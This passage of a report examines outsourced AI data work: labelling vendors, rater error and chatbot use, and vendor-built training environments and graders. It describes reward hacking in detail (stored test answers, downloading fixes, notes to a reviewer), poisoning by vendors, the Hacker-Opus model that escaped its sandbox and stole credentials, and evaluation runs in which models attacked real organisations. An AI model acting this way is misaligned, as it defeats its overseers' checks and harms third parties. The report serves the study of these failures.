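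A vendor that depends on a large client should have more reason to be careful, because it has more to lose from poor work. That reason is weaker if the client might leave suddenly whatever the vendor does. In the earlier illustration, skipping the work saved a direct supplier $4 a task, but a 20 per cent chance of being caught and losing the $30 contract made the expected loss $6, so the supplier took care. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that the client will leave anyway, careful work protects only $18 of the contract. The expected loss from skipping the work then falls to $3.60, which is less than the $4 saved, so skipping it becomes more profitable.

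Buyers set standards for their vendors. Amazon referred Silva to supply chain standards that require all its suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Appen said it had introduced pay rates that at least match the local minimum wage. But Amazon advertises that it screens the labelling vendors it recommends to its cloud customers for computer security and for whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and Silva found no sign that it screens them for working conditions.

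The security concern behind such checks is reasonable. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a policy paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) estimates that each leading AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on annotation. Vendors help build parts of the training process and can learn which abilities a lab is trying to improve. A vendor's hostile owner could steal those plans or poison the data by deliberately inserting examples that make the model misbehave. Hovde wants the US government to review foreign investment in these firms more closely.

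Hovde's paper makes an argument about what could happen and does not measure poisoned labels or working conditions. It is useful here because sabotage and carelessness need different checks. A tired worker makes mistakes in many places, so a random sample of the labels will probably contain some. A saboteur can alter 50 examples in 100,000 and leave the rest correct, and a random sample of 500 would miss all 50 about 78 per cent of the time. Hovde thinks foreign vendors are acceptable as long as they gain more from a reputation for good data than from serving a government. A vendor gains less from that reputation if its customers may leave however good the data is.

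### Sama from the smart-glasses reports to liquidation

According to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Sama began working for Meta in 2017, when about 1,500 staff labelled data under the contract. It gave up its work for OpenAI in early 2022 and left content moderation in 2023, then concentrated on jobs such as labelling data for AI.

In late February 2026 two Swedish newspapers published accounts from Sama workers in Nairobi who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses. The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta said that, to improve the product, contractors sometimes review material people share with its AI, and that users clearly consent to this. The British data protection regulator wrote to Meta about the report, and Kenya's opened an investigation.

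In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a worker using the pseudonym Grace says that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story came out. She also describes a search for whoever had talked to the journalists and a threat to "deal with" them. This is one worker's account, and neither company answered Arends's questions. Meta told the BBC that it had paused the work while it looked into the workers' claims.

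On 16 April Sama announced that Meta was ending a major contract and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work. The staff had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported a letter from Sama telling its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. The company blamed lawsuits. Former content moderators have been suing Sama and Meta in Kenya for years. Losing the Meta contract must also have hurt Sama, but the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed to its closure.

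Meta said it left because Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama answered that it had consistently met them and that nobody had ever notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes Meta wanted to stop workers talking about what they saw, and called Meta's standards "standards of secrecy". Meta didn't address that allegation when the BBC asked about it.

The workers' disclosure concerned the privacy of the people in the videos, not the quality of the labels, and no one has shown that the glasses' AI became less accurate or more dangerous. But Sama's collapse does make assurance harder, because the people who could explain labelling decisions to Meta have gone, including Grace, who had more than ten years' experience. Meta may still have the labels and instructions, since she said that everything except some of the time tracking ran on its software. A smaller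 buyer that left its records with the vendor could lose those too.

If workers had told Meta privately that they were watching people undress, Meta could have filtered the videos before newspapers heard of them. Someone may have told Meta, but neither company has published its internal complaints. Whatever the reason for the redundancies, workers at other vendors have now seen more than a thousand people lose their jobs within two months of a disclosure, which may discourage them from raising concerns.

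### Chatbots that do the labelling

Labellers with short deadlines can meet them by asking a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired 44 people on Mechanical Turk to shorten summaries of medical research. They checked keystroke records for copying and pasting, and used a program trained to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

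In a later experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used AI to write summaries when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with AI were often good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained less of the essential information. A buyer that wants accurate summaries might therefore prefer that workers use AI, but AI-written responses are useless to a buyer that wants to know what people think.

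These figures describe crowdworkers who were writing text three years ago. They don't show how often a lawyer or doctor at a vendor in 2026 asks a chatbot to choose between two answers, which leaves far less trace than a pasted paragraph. The practice has continued, though. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that people who train and evaluate ChatGPT had cheated by using AI. Schwartz (2026) also covered the story in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes how contractors were removed for breaking internal rules, which forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI-text detectors.

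The removals show that somebody was checking. They don't reveal how common the practice is, because the careful cheats are still at work.

When a rater uses a chatbot to produce a safety label, the harm depends on whether the chatbot shares the weakness the rater is supposed to find in the model. Suppose a model tends to overlook a dangerous combination of two drugs. If the rater asks the same model to review its answer, it will probably overlook the combination again, and the developer will record the result as human approval. Developers also use models as raters on purpose, sometimes with good results, but then they know a model is doing the rating and can test it. If the rater hides the chatbot's involvement, the developer wrongly believes it has an independent check.

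### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Labellers would disagree even with plenty of time and good pay. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers which of two summaries was better, and gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent.

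Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers much more freedom to decide what made an answer helpful or harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) reports that the workers and researchers agreed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Better instructions may explain some of the gap in agreement between the two projects, but choosing between summaries is also a narrower task than judging open-ended conversations.

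If each comparison has one right answer and two raters make mistakes independently, both with accuracy a, they agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate raters choose between two options and make errors independently, agreement of 73 per cent implies that each is right about 84 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough at best. When they disagree about taste, neither is wrong. If they make the same mistakes, perhaps because the guideline omits something or they consulted the same chatbot, their true accuracy is lower than the estimate.

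### What bad labels do to the model

A reward model can still rank answers correctly when many of its labels are wrong at random. For example, if two answers are three points apart, about 95 raters in 100 prefer the better one. Flipping 16 per cent of the labels at random lowers the apparent share to about 81 in 100 and shrinks the fitted difference to about 1.4 points. The better answer still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes that result more certain.

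Shared mistakes are worse because collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out. Suppose raters compare a polished but false answer with a plain but true one, and 80 per cent of hurried raters choose the false answer, but only 10 per cent of careful raters do. If 60 per cent of the ratings come from hurried raters, the false answer wins 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). The reward model will learn to score it higher, and more labels from the same mix of raters won't correct that. The true answer wins only if less than about 57 per cent of the ratings are hurried. A shorter time limit could push a dataset above that threshold even if every rater follows the rules.

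Experiments support parts of this reasoning. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added random errors to preference data before training. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points could reduce the trained model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answers were judged better, by as much as 30 points. The win rate measures general answer quality, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous behaviour.

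*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, bears more directly on the effect of short time limits. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for an imperfect human judge. People then had three to ten minutes per task to check the results. Training made the models more convincing to these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The study didn't compare shorter and longer time limits, so it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped.

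Google disputes that its raters' work reaches its models so directly. It told the Guardian that the ratings are among many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That doesn't rule out an indirect effect. About 16,000 contract raters score Google's search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no single score changes a page's ranking, but that together the scores help to test and train the ranking system. Search ranking and Gemini are different systems, so this doesn't contradict Google's statement about its AI models.

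Even if Google uses the Gemini ratings only to measure quality and not for training, hurried raters could affect what users get. Google might compare two versions of Gemini and release the one raters preferred. If the raters had no time to check facts, that could be the more persuasive version rather than the more accurate one.

### Better-paid experts and closer checks

AI companies could answer that these problems belong to an older and cheaper kind of data work. They now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers, have other people review the results, and remove contractors who cheat. Each lab spends around $1 billion a year, which can pay for a lot of checking. The agreement rates at OpenAI in 2020 also suggest that labellers with clear instructions and regular feedback can agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another.

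Conditions also look better when compared with the jobs that workers would otherwise have. Vota describes an experiment by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, who randomly divided 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training into groups. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group. Among women, the difference was 60 per cent. Training without the referral made no difference. The centre paid about $301 a month, roughly two and a half times the formal minimum wage, although Grace was earning about $230 before tax when she lost her job in 2026.

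This evidence is stronger than any of the testimony because referrals were assigned at random. But it doesn't show whether the labels were good, since Sama's jobs could have raised incomes whatever the quality of its labels. Similarly, the complaints about GlobalLogic can be fair without Gemini being unsafe.

The argument from expertise is most convincing when a professional judges work in her own field and someone can check the result, as with a tax calculation. It can fail elsewhere. GlobalLogic's super raters included people with doctorates in physics, but the company still sent raters questions they weren't qualified to judge. Bianet reports that the better-paid part of the industry includes people with full-time jobs who do AI training in their off-hours. A buyer therefore can't tell from a list of a vendor's qualified staff who rated a particular answer or how tired they were.

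A developer could measure how time pressure affects ratings fairly cheaply. It could give raters 30 minutes each for 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and 15 minutes each for another 1,000, then ask specialists to grade the ratings without knowing which time limit applied. At GlobalLogic's starting wage for super raters, the raters' time would cost about $16,000. If the shorter limit raised the error rate from 16 to 21 per cent, a test of this size would usually detect the difference. The developer could then train a small reward model on each set and check whether the one trained on the 15-minute ratings more often gives false answers higher scores than true ones, although this would probably require more than 1,000 ratings per set.

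## Training environments and graders bought from vendors

Developers buy many of their training environments from outside firms, and the grader usually comes with the environment. Unlike a rater's mistake, which spoils one label, a mistake in the grader can affect every attempt a model makes at a task.

### How a flaw in a grader becomes a lesson

A vendor's task might ask for a program that sorts any list of numbers. The test suite runs the program on three lists, one of them 3, 1, 2, and checks that the output is in order. A model that has seen the tests can pass without writing any sorting code. Its program just stores the answer for each test list, so it prints 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. It gets full marks but would fail on a fourth list. Current AI agents do cheat like this, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

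In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average. Suppose eight attempts at a sorting task are scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and one sorts properly, one passes by printing stored answers and six fail. The average is 0.25, so both passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75, and training reinforces faking as strongly as sorting. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the fake passes, with an advantage of 0.875, and training rewards only faking.

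A simplified formula shows how this builds up over many rounds:

new odds of cheating = old odds × e^(η(c − h))

Here c and h are the average scores of cheating and honest attempts, and η sets the strength of each update. Suppose the model initially cheats in one of every 100 attempts, every cheat passes, and η is 0.5. The model will cheat half the time after about 46 rounds if honest attempts pass 80 per cent of the time, and after about ten rounds if they pass 10 per cent of the time. With a flawed grader, the model therefore learns to cheat fastest on hard tasks, and developers want hard tasks because a model learns little from those it can already do.

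### Who builds environments and what buyers complain about

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Specialist start-ups build many of the environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing now sell them too, and one founder said these companies' main advantage was that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project quickly. AI developers also build their own environments, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps their plans secret. Some software companies probably help build environments around their own products.

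Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times more for exclusive use. The company Mechanize estimates that computing costs about $2,400 per task during training, so a broken task can waste more money than the buyer paid for it. Investors expect the market to grow. In July 2026 one vendor, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million from backers that included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

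The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and a founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Buyers also look at how often a model passes. If it never does, the task may be impossible, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, or a person who had solved the task without seeing the answer. The pass rate alone is weak evidence, because an impossible task that a model passes 3 per cent of the time by cheating would look well calibrated. Someone has to read the successful attempts to see whether the model cheated.

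Buyers complain that the environments vendors sell are often faulty. Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Gemini, warns vendors in the newsletter Latent Space that broken environments make models worse. The newsletter's introduction to the article lists other common faults, including vendors that don't read the model's attempts, vendors that don't employ experts in the subject, and environments that let a model notice it is in a test. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "everyone" has AI write a buggy copy of a website, which is no use for training. Another worried about how to stop contractors from having language models do their work, a problem that also affects data labelling.

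SkyeSharkie, a pseudonymous former employee of a training-data vendor, described the same problem in August 2026. By this account, nearly all the vendor's environments were rushed, and the company encouraged both staff and models to work around the faults to collect the reward. This is one person's unverified account of an unnamed company. The interviews are broader but give no defect rates, and some of the people who called quality control difficult sell quality-control services.

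Vendors often can't tell whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to generate examples for a model to imitate. A gap in the grader matters most in reinforcement learning, because the model tries repeatedly for a high score and is more likely to find the gap.

### How often tests accept wrong work

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and a model passes a task if its fix satisfies the project's tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), first published in June 2026 and revised in November, examines whether wrong fixes can also pass. Rajan had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 try to write such fixes, then ran each one that passed beside the project's own fix to compare their behaviour. Of 49 tasks, 11 (22.4 per cent) accepted a fix that behaved differently. The June version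 had reported 28.6 per cent, but on three tasks the supposed cheat turned out to be the correct fix.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat an average of 57.8 per cent of the same tasks. The tests hadn't changed, so the share of hackable tasks depends on which model attacks them. Both models saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 beat 32 per cent. Some of the differing fixes may also be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the two original figures to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent.

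In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a larger probe of 1,860 tasks from five open benchmarks for command-line agents. They told three leading models to cheat but didn't show them the graders' code. A language model, with some human checking, judged that cheats had succeeded in 409 environments, or 22 per cent. The match with Rajan's 22.4 per cent is a coincidence, as the tasks, attackers and definitions all differ.

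These audits measure what a grader would let through if a model tried to cheat, but models cheat less when nobody has told them to. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks got past the graders on 9 of 112 tasks, but his reviewers confirmed only 12 errors among 1,344 passing fixes from leading models on the public leaderboard. Reinforcement learning could bring actual cheating closer to what the graders would let through, since it rewards a cheat each time the model happens to find one.

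Rajan also examined data that developers had already used for training. One public set contains 5,016 worked solutions used to fine-tune an open coding model, each included because it passed its tests. He ran 873 that differed from the reference fix, and a language model judged 60 of them (6.9 per cent) to be wrong. In a second training set the rate was 5.4 per cent. One wrong fix detected the random numbers in the tests and returned answers from a table, much like the fake sorting program. No person labelled these cases, and based on two other model reviews, the first set's rate could be as low as 6.4 or as high as 10.5 per cent.

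It is less clear how much such examples harm a model. Rajan makes no claim about that and cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed a model's score on new problems by only 0.20 points. But that experiment measured programming skill, and a model could become more willing to cheat without becoming less skilled.

### Flaws found during a real training run

The company General Reasoning audited 147 environments before training Avalon-M1-Mini on them. During training, it ran a new round of audits every one to three days, each covering about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these addressed crashes, time limits and other faults rather than cheating.

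The most common cheating risk was that environments gave away the answer. Sixty environments returned some form of it to the model, often in the feedback on a failed attempt. In others, the model could earn marks with almost no work. One task was to build a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. In another task, the model was supposed to write a database server in the programming language Rust, but it wrote a Rust program that only started a server written in Python.

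When one loophole was closed, the model often found another. Several environments held a copy of a software project whose history included the correct fix. After the company removed that history from one of them, the model downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues discovered many types of flaw from the model's behavior before anyone spotted them in the code, and they call the model "the most thorough auditor". The vendor sees this evidence only if the buyer shares it.

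| Audit | Material | Used for | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Public benchmark | 22.4% accept a fix that behaves differently, or 57.8% with a stronger attacker |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks | Public benchmarks | 22% hackable by models told to cheat |
| Rajan | 873 and 485 solutions from two public sets | Training open models | 6.9% and 5.4% wrong but rewarded |
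| Zarov and colleagues | 147 environments | Training Avalon-M1-Mini | 305 fixes of all kinds |

None of these audits compares environments that a developer bought with ones it built itself. Private environments could be better than the public ones, because buyers pay for quality control, or worse, because fewer outsiders look at them.

### Checklists as graders

Much of the market's growth is in office work, where the grader is often a language model applying a checklist. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied such graders at Scale AI, itself a data vendor, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained small open models to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Three leading models then rechecked the answers against the same checklists.

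With the weak grader, the scores rose much faster than the quality. Early in the medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the points newly credited to the model, and by the end they rejected 65 per cent. A typical mistake was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer covered only one part. With the strong grader, the share rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

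A stronger grader didn't make up for a poor checklist. After the model was trained with the strong grader, judges using the checklist preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without the checklist preferred the original's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise. A developer that buys checklists from a vendor and supplies its own grader can therefore get high scores and worse answers without either company noticing, unless someone also judges the answers without the checklist.

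### Anthropic's environment freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and flaws began to appear faster than they were fixed.

There had already been a warning in February, when a model in training started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Someone noticed quickly, so Anthropic lost only three days of training when it went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the environments.

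In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software, wrote a specification that every environment and reward has to meet, and asked owners to test their environments. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

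Some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Reviewers may stop looking closely when most warnings are wrong, which can happen even if the monitor catches most flaws. For example, if 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 80 of them but also flags 15 per cent of the sound ones, only 80 of its 215 warnings are correct. These figures are hypothetical, as Anthropic has not published its own. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

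Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flawed environments came from vendors. It asked the owners to fix environments "they'd built", so some were presumably built in-house. Some runs also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic traced to its own software. The account is good evidence that flawed environments matter, but it doesn't show that outsourcing causes the flaws.

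Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, quotes SkyeSharkie as saying that people in the industry reported that Anthropic had paused purchases from data vendors because of poor quality and was enlarging the team that checks outsourced data. SkyeSharkie also blamed the AI companies for placing orders that encourage the faults they complain about. Anthropic has confirmed neither the pause nor the reason for it.

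### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

To find out what such flaws do, Anthropic trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its real environments that it knew to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated computer-security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. Another language model simulated the systems it attacked, so the attacks harmed no real systems.

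The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, and none of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly, so the training on flawed environments is the likely cause. The public models are only a rough substitute for the ideal comparison, a model trained for equally long on sound environments, because the rest of their training differed too. All 80 environments in the experiment were flawed, compared with somewhat more than a tenth in Anthropic's normal mix, so lighter exposure may have a much smaller effect. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to its models' misconduct in outside security tests in July 2026, but does not think they were the only cause.

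Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no grader. Mowshowitz notes that an automated alignment score improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20, where lower is better. A deployer that tested only ordinary conversations could therefore have approved this model. The case for evidence about a model's inputs is strongest here, since a tester with a list of flawed environments would have known to include tasks with a grader that the model could cheat. Impossible tasks would have been especially revealing because, according to Mowshowitz, they raised the rate of cheating from 37 to 97 per cent.

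### Testing an environment before accepting it

A buyer can test an environment before training on it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes releasing an environment only if honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. For the sorting task, the honest solutions might be two programs that sort in different ways, and the cheats might include the program with stored answers and one that rewrites the tests. The program with stored answers would score 1 on the original three lists, so the task would fail the check. The vendor could fix the task by generating new lists for each attempt.

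The honest solutions guard against graders that are too strict. Zarov and colleagues point out that a model learns from a mistaken zero as if it were a real result. Repairs often make graders too strict. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block cheats, 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one run without a check against that fix, a second model judged seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of running the tests rather than a model's opinion that they work.

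Scripted cheats cover only tricks that somebody has thought of. A tougher check is to give a capable model time to attack the grader. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system for turning software into training environments, has one AI agent build each environment and another audit it. The auditor is told to treat the builder as an adversary and ignore its comments. Zeng and colleagues alternate attacks with repairs. On 102 tasks, their method cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, while the model's success rate when it attempted the tasks honestly fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 per cent. But when the attacker could read the grader's code, it still succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time.

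Some requirements concern how a model does a task, and the result doesn't show whether the model met them. Ghosh asked Claude models to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secrets. The models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 runs, which a grader that checked only the final state would have missed. Ghosh's system signs a record of each action as it happens, outside the model's reach, and anyone with that record can recalculate the score. His company sells licenses to further tasks, so he has an interest in buyers adopting the method, but the code and three tasks are public for others to check.

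No environment can pass permanently. In Rajan's audit, a newer model beat more than twice as many of the same tasks as its predecessor. A certificate should therefore list the version of the environment and the model that attacked it, and the buyer should repeat the test when either changes. Ghosh's scheme adds every newly discovered cheat to the set that the environment's next version must defeat.

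### Who should pay for the checks

Checking tasks costs little compared with training on them. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $83 for each task in the original set. If a tenth of a developer's tasks are useless and each uses $2,400 of computing, the developer wastes an average of $240 per task. A similar effort would then recover its cost by catching just over a third of the bad tasks. It would still miss some, as the SWE-bench Pro effort did. Rajan later found cheats for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set.

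The vendor is best placed to pay for checks before delivery because it knows how the grader works and can spread the cost over several customers if the sale isn't exclusive. If a thorough check costs $500 and five developers buy the task, each pays $100 through the price instead of $500 for its own check. Some vendors say they already run such checks. Centific reports that audits before delivery caught six failures in environments it had built. It says each failure led to a safeguard that it now applies to all its environments.

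The buyer still has to run and pay for its own acceptance test, because the vendor usually can't use the buyer's unreleased models, which may find cheats that public ones miss. A fixed price per task also rewards quantity over care, as with other work whose quality is hard to measure. The buyer could hold back $300 of a $1,000 price until the task has been through a training run. A vendor might fear that the buyer would invent a fault to keep the money. A score that both sides can recalculate would help settle such a dispute.

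It seems fair for the vendor to repair, at its own expense, any task that a model can pass using a cheat already known at delivery. If only a newer model could have found the flaw, the buyer has more reason to pay, perhaps through a maintenance fee. In both cases the buyer has to show the vendor how the model cheated, which may reveal something about an unreleased model. If the buyer withholds this information, the vendor can go on selling the flawed task to other developers.

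## Outside testers and vendors: shared assumptions and access

A developer that buys a training environment can run it on its own computers and look for faults. But when an outside firm tests a model, the model often works inside the tester's environment, so each firm controls only part of the setup. The two firms can then easily make an interface assumption, a condition that each believes the other has checked. A homeowner and an electrician make one if each thinks the other has switched off the power. This can happen even when both are careful and do everything they think is their job.

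Adding a second firm can make a fault more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a firm that knows it is working alone always checks a setting and misses 10 per cent of faults. Two other firms check equally well, but each skips the check 30 per cent of the time because it expects the other to do it. Each finds a fault with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so if they act independently, both miss it with probability 0.37² ≈ 0.14. The pair does better than the single firm only if each skips less than about 24 per cent of its checks.

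### How tests of Claude reached real companies

Irregular tests AI models for security risks, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. In the tests that went wrong, Irregular had built the environment, and Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

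Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model entered an outside organisation's real systems. Four runs hit the same organisation, which shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then entered a security company's systems. In the remaining run, the model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

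The earliest of these runs dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until July. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions.

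### What each company knew

According to Anthropic, neither company knew that the machines were online. Anthropic knew what it had told the model, and Irregular was better placed to know how it had set up the machines, but apparently nobody checked whether the two matched.

Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which suggest different errors. A misconfiguration means someone meant to close the connection and failed, whereas a misunderstanding could mean someone left it open on purpose, thinking the customer wanted it that way. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* doesn't settle which happened. The company writes that the access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it promises clearer agreements with customers about each test's set-up and assumptions. A written agreement would prevent a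 misunderstanding, but a connection test before the run would catch either error.

The companies had other chances to prevent the intrusions. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but it missed this match. Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where the model could search. Irregular says the model's instructions did include the simulated target's internal addresses, but providing those addresses doesn't forbid a model to look elsewhere. Irregular may also have been short of time, since it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests involving thousands of simulations.

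Reading the transcripts afterwards was a weak safeguard. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six runs. A single connection attempt before the exercise starts shows whether a machine can reach the internet.

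### A further case and a changed explanation

In August Anthropic found another incident while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed some runs with internet access. In one of these, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, therefore counts four incidents in seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner. The fault went undiscovered for about six months.

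Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security tests. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. It re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, from several points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the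 time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. Both explanations can be true. Irregular can close the connection, but a model's tendency to ignore evidence would still be a problem for everyone who deploys it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and staff and an eight-week period, which the two can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies involved.

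### One vendor, three developers

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them entered a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. The shared vendor exposed three competitors to the same fault, but it could also warn the others once one of them found the problem.

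It is unclear whether the fault affected anyone else. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson declined to go into details when asked whether other clients had experienced it. Irregular's later account gives no total either. It describes the public disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". That may fairly describe the cause, but each organisation whose systems a model entered had a separate incident.

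Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also complained that Irregular's account gives no dates and no way to verify the promised improvements. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noticed that Irregular gives three reasons for the name clash: a human oversight, an obscure web address, and the constant creation of new addresses. One of Irregular's proposals, to repeat the name check before every run, directly addresses only the last reason.

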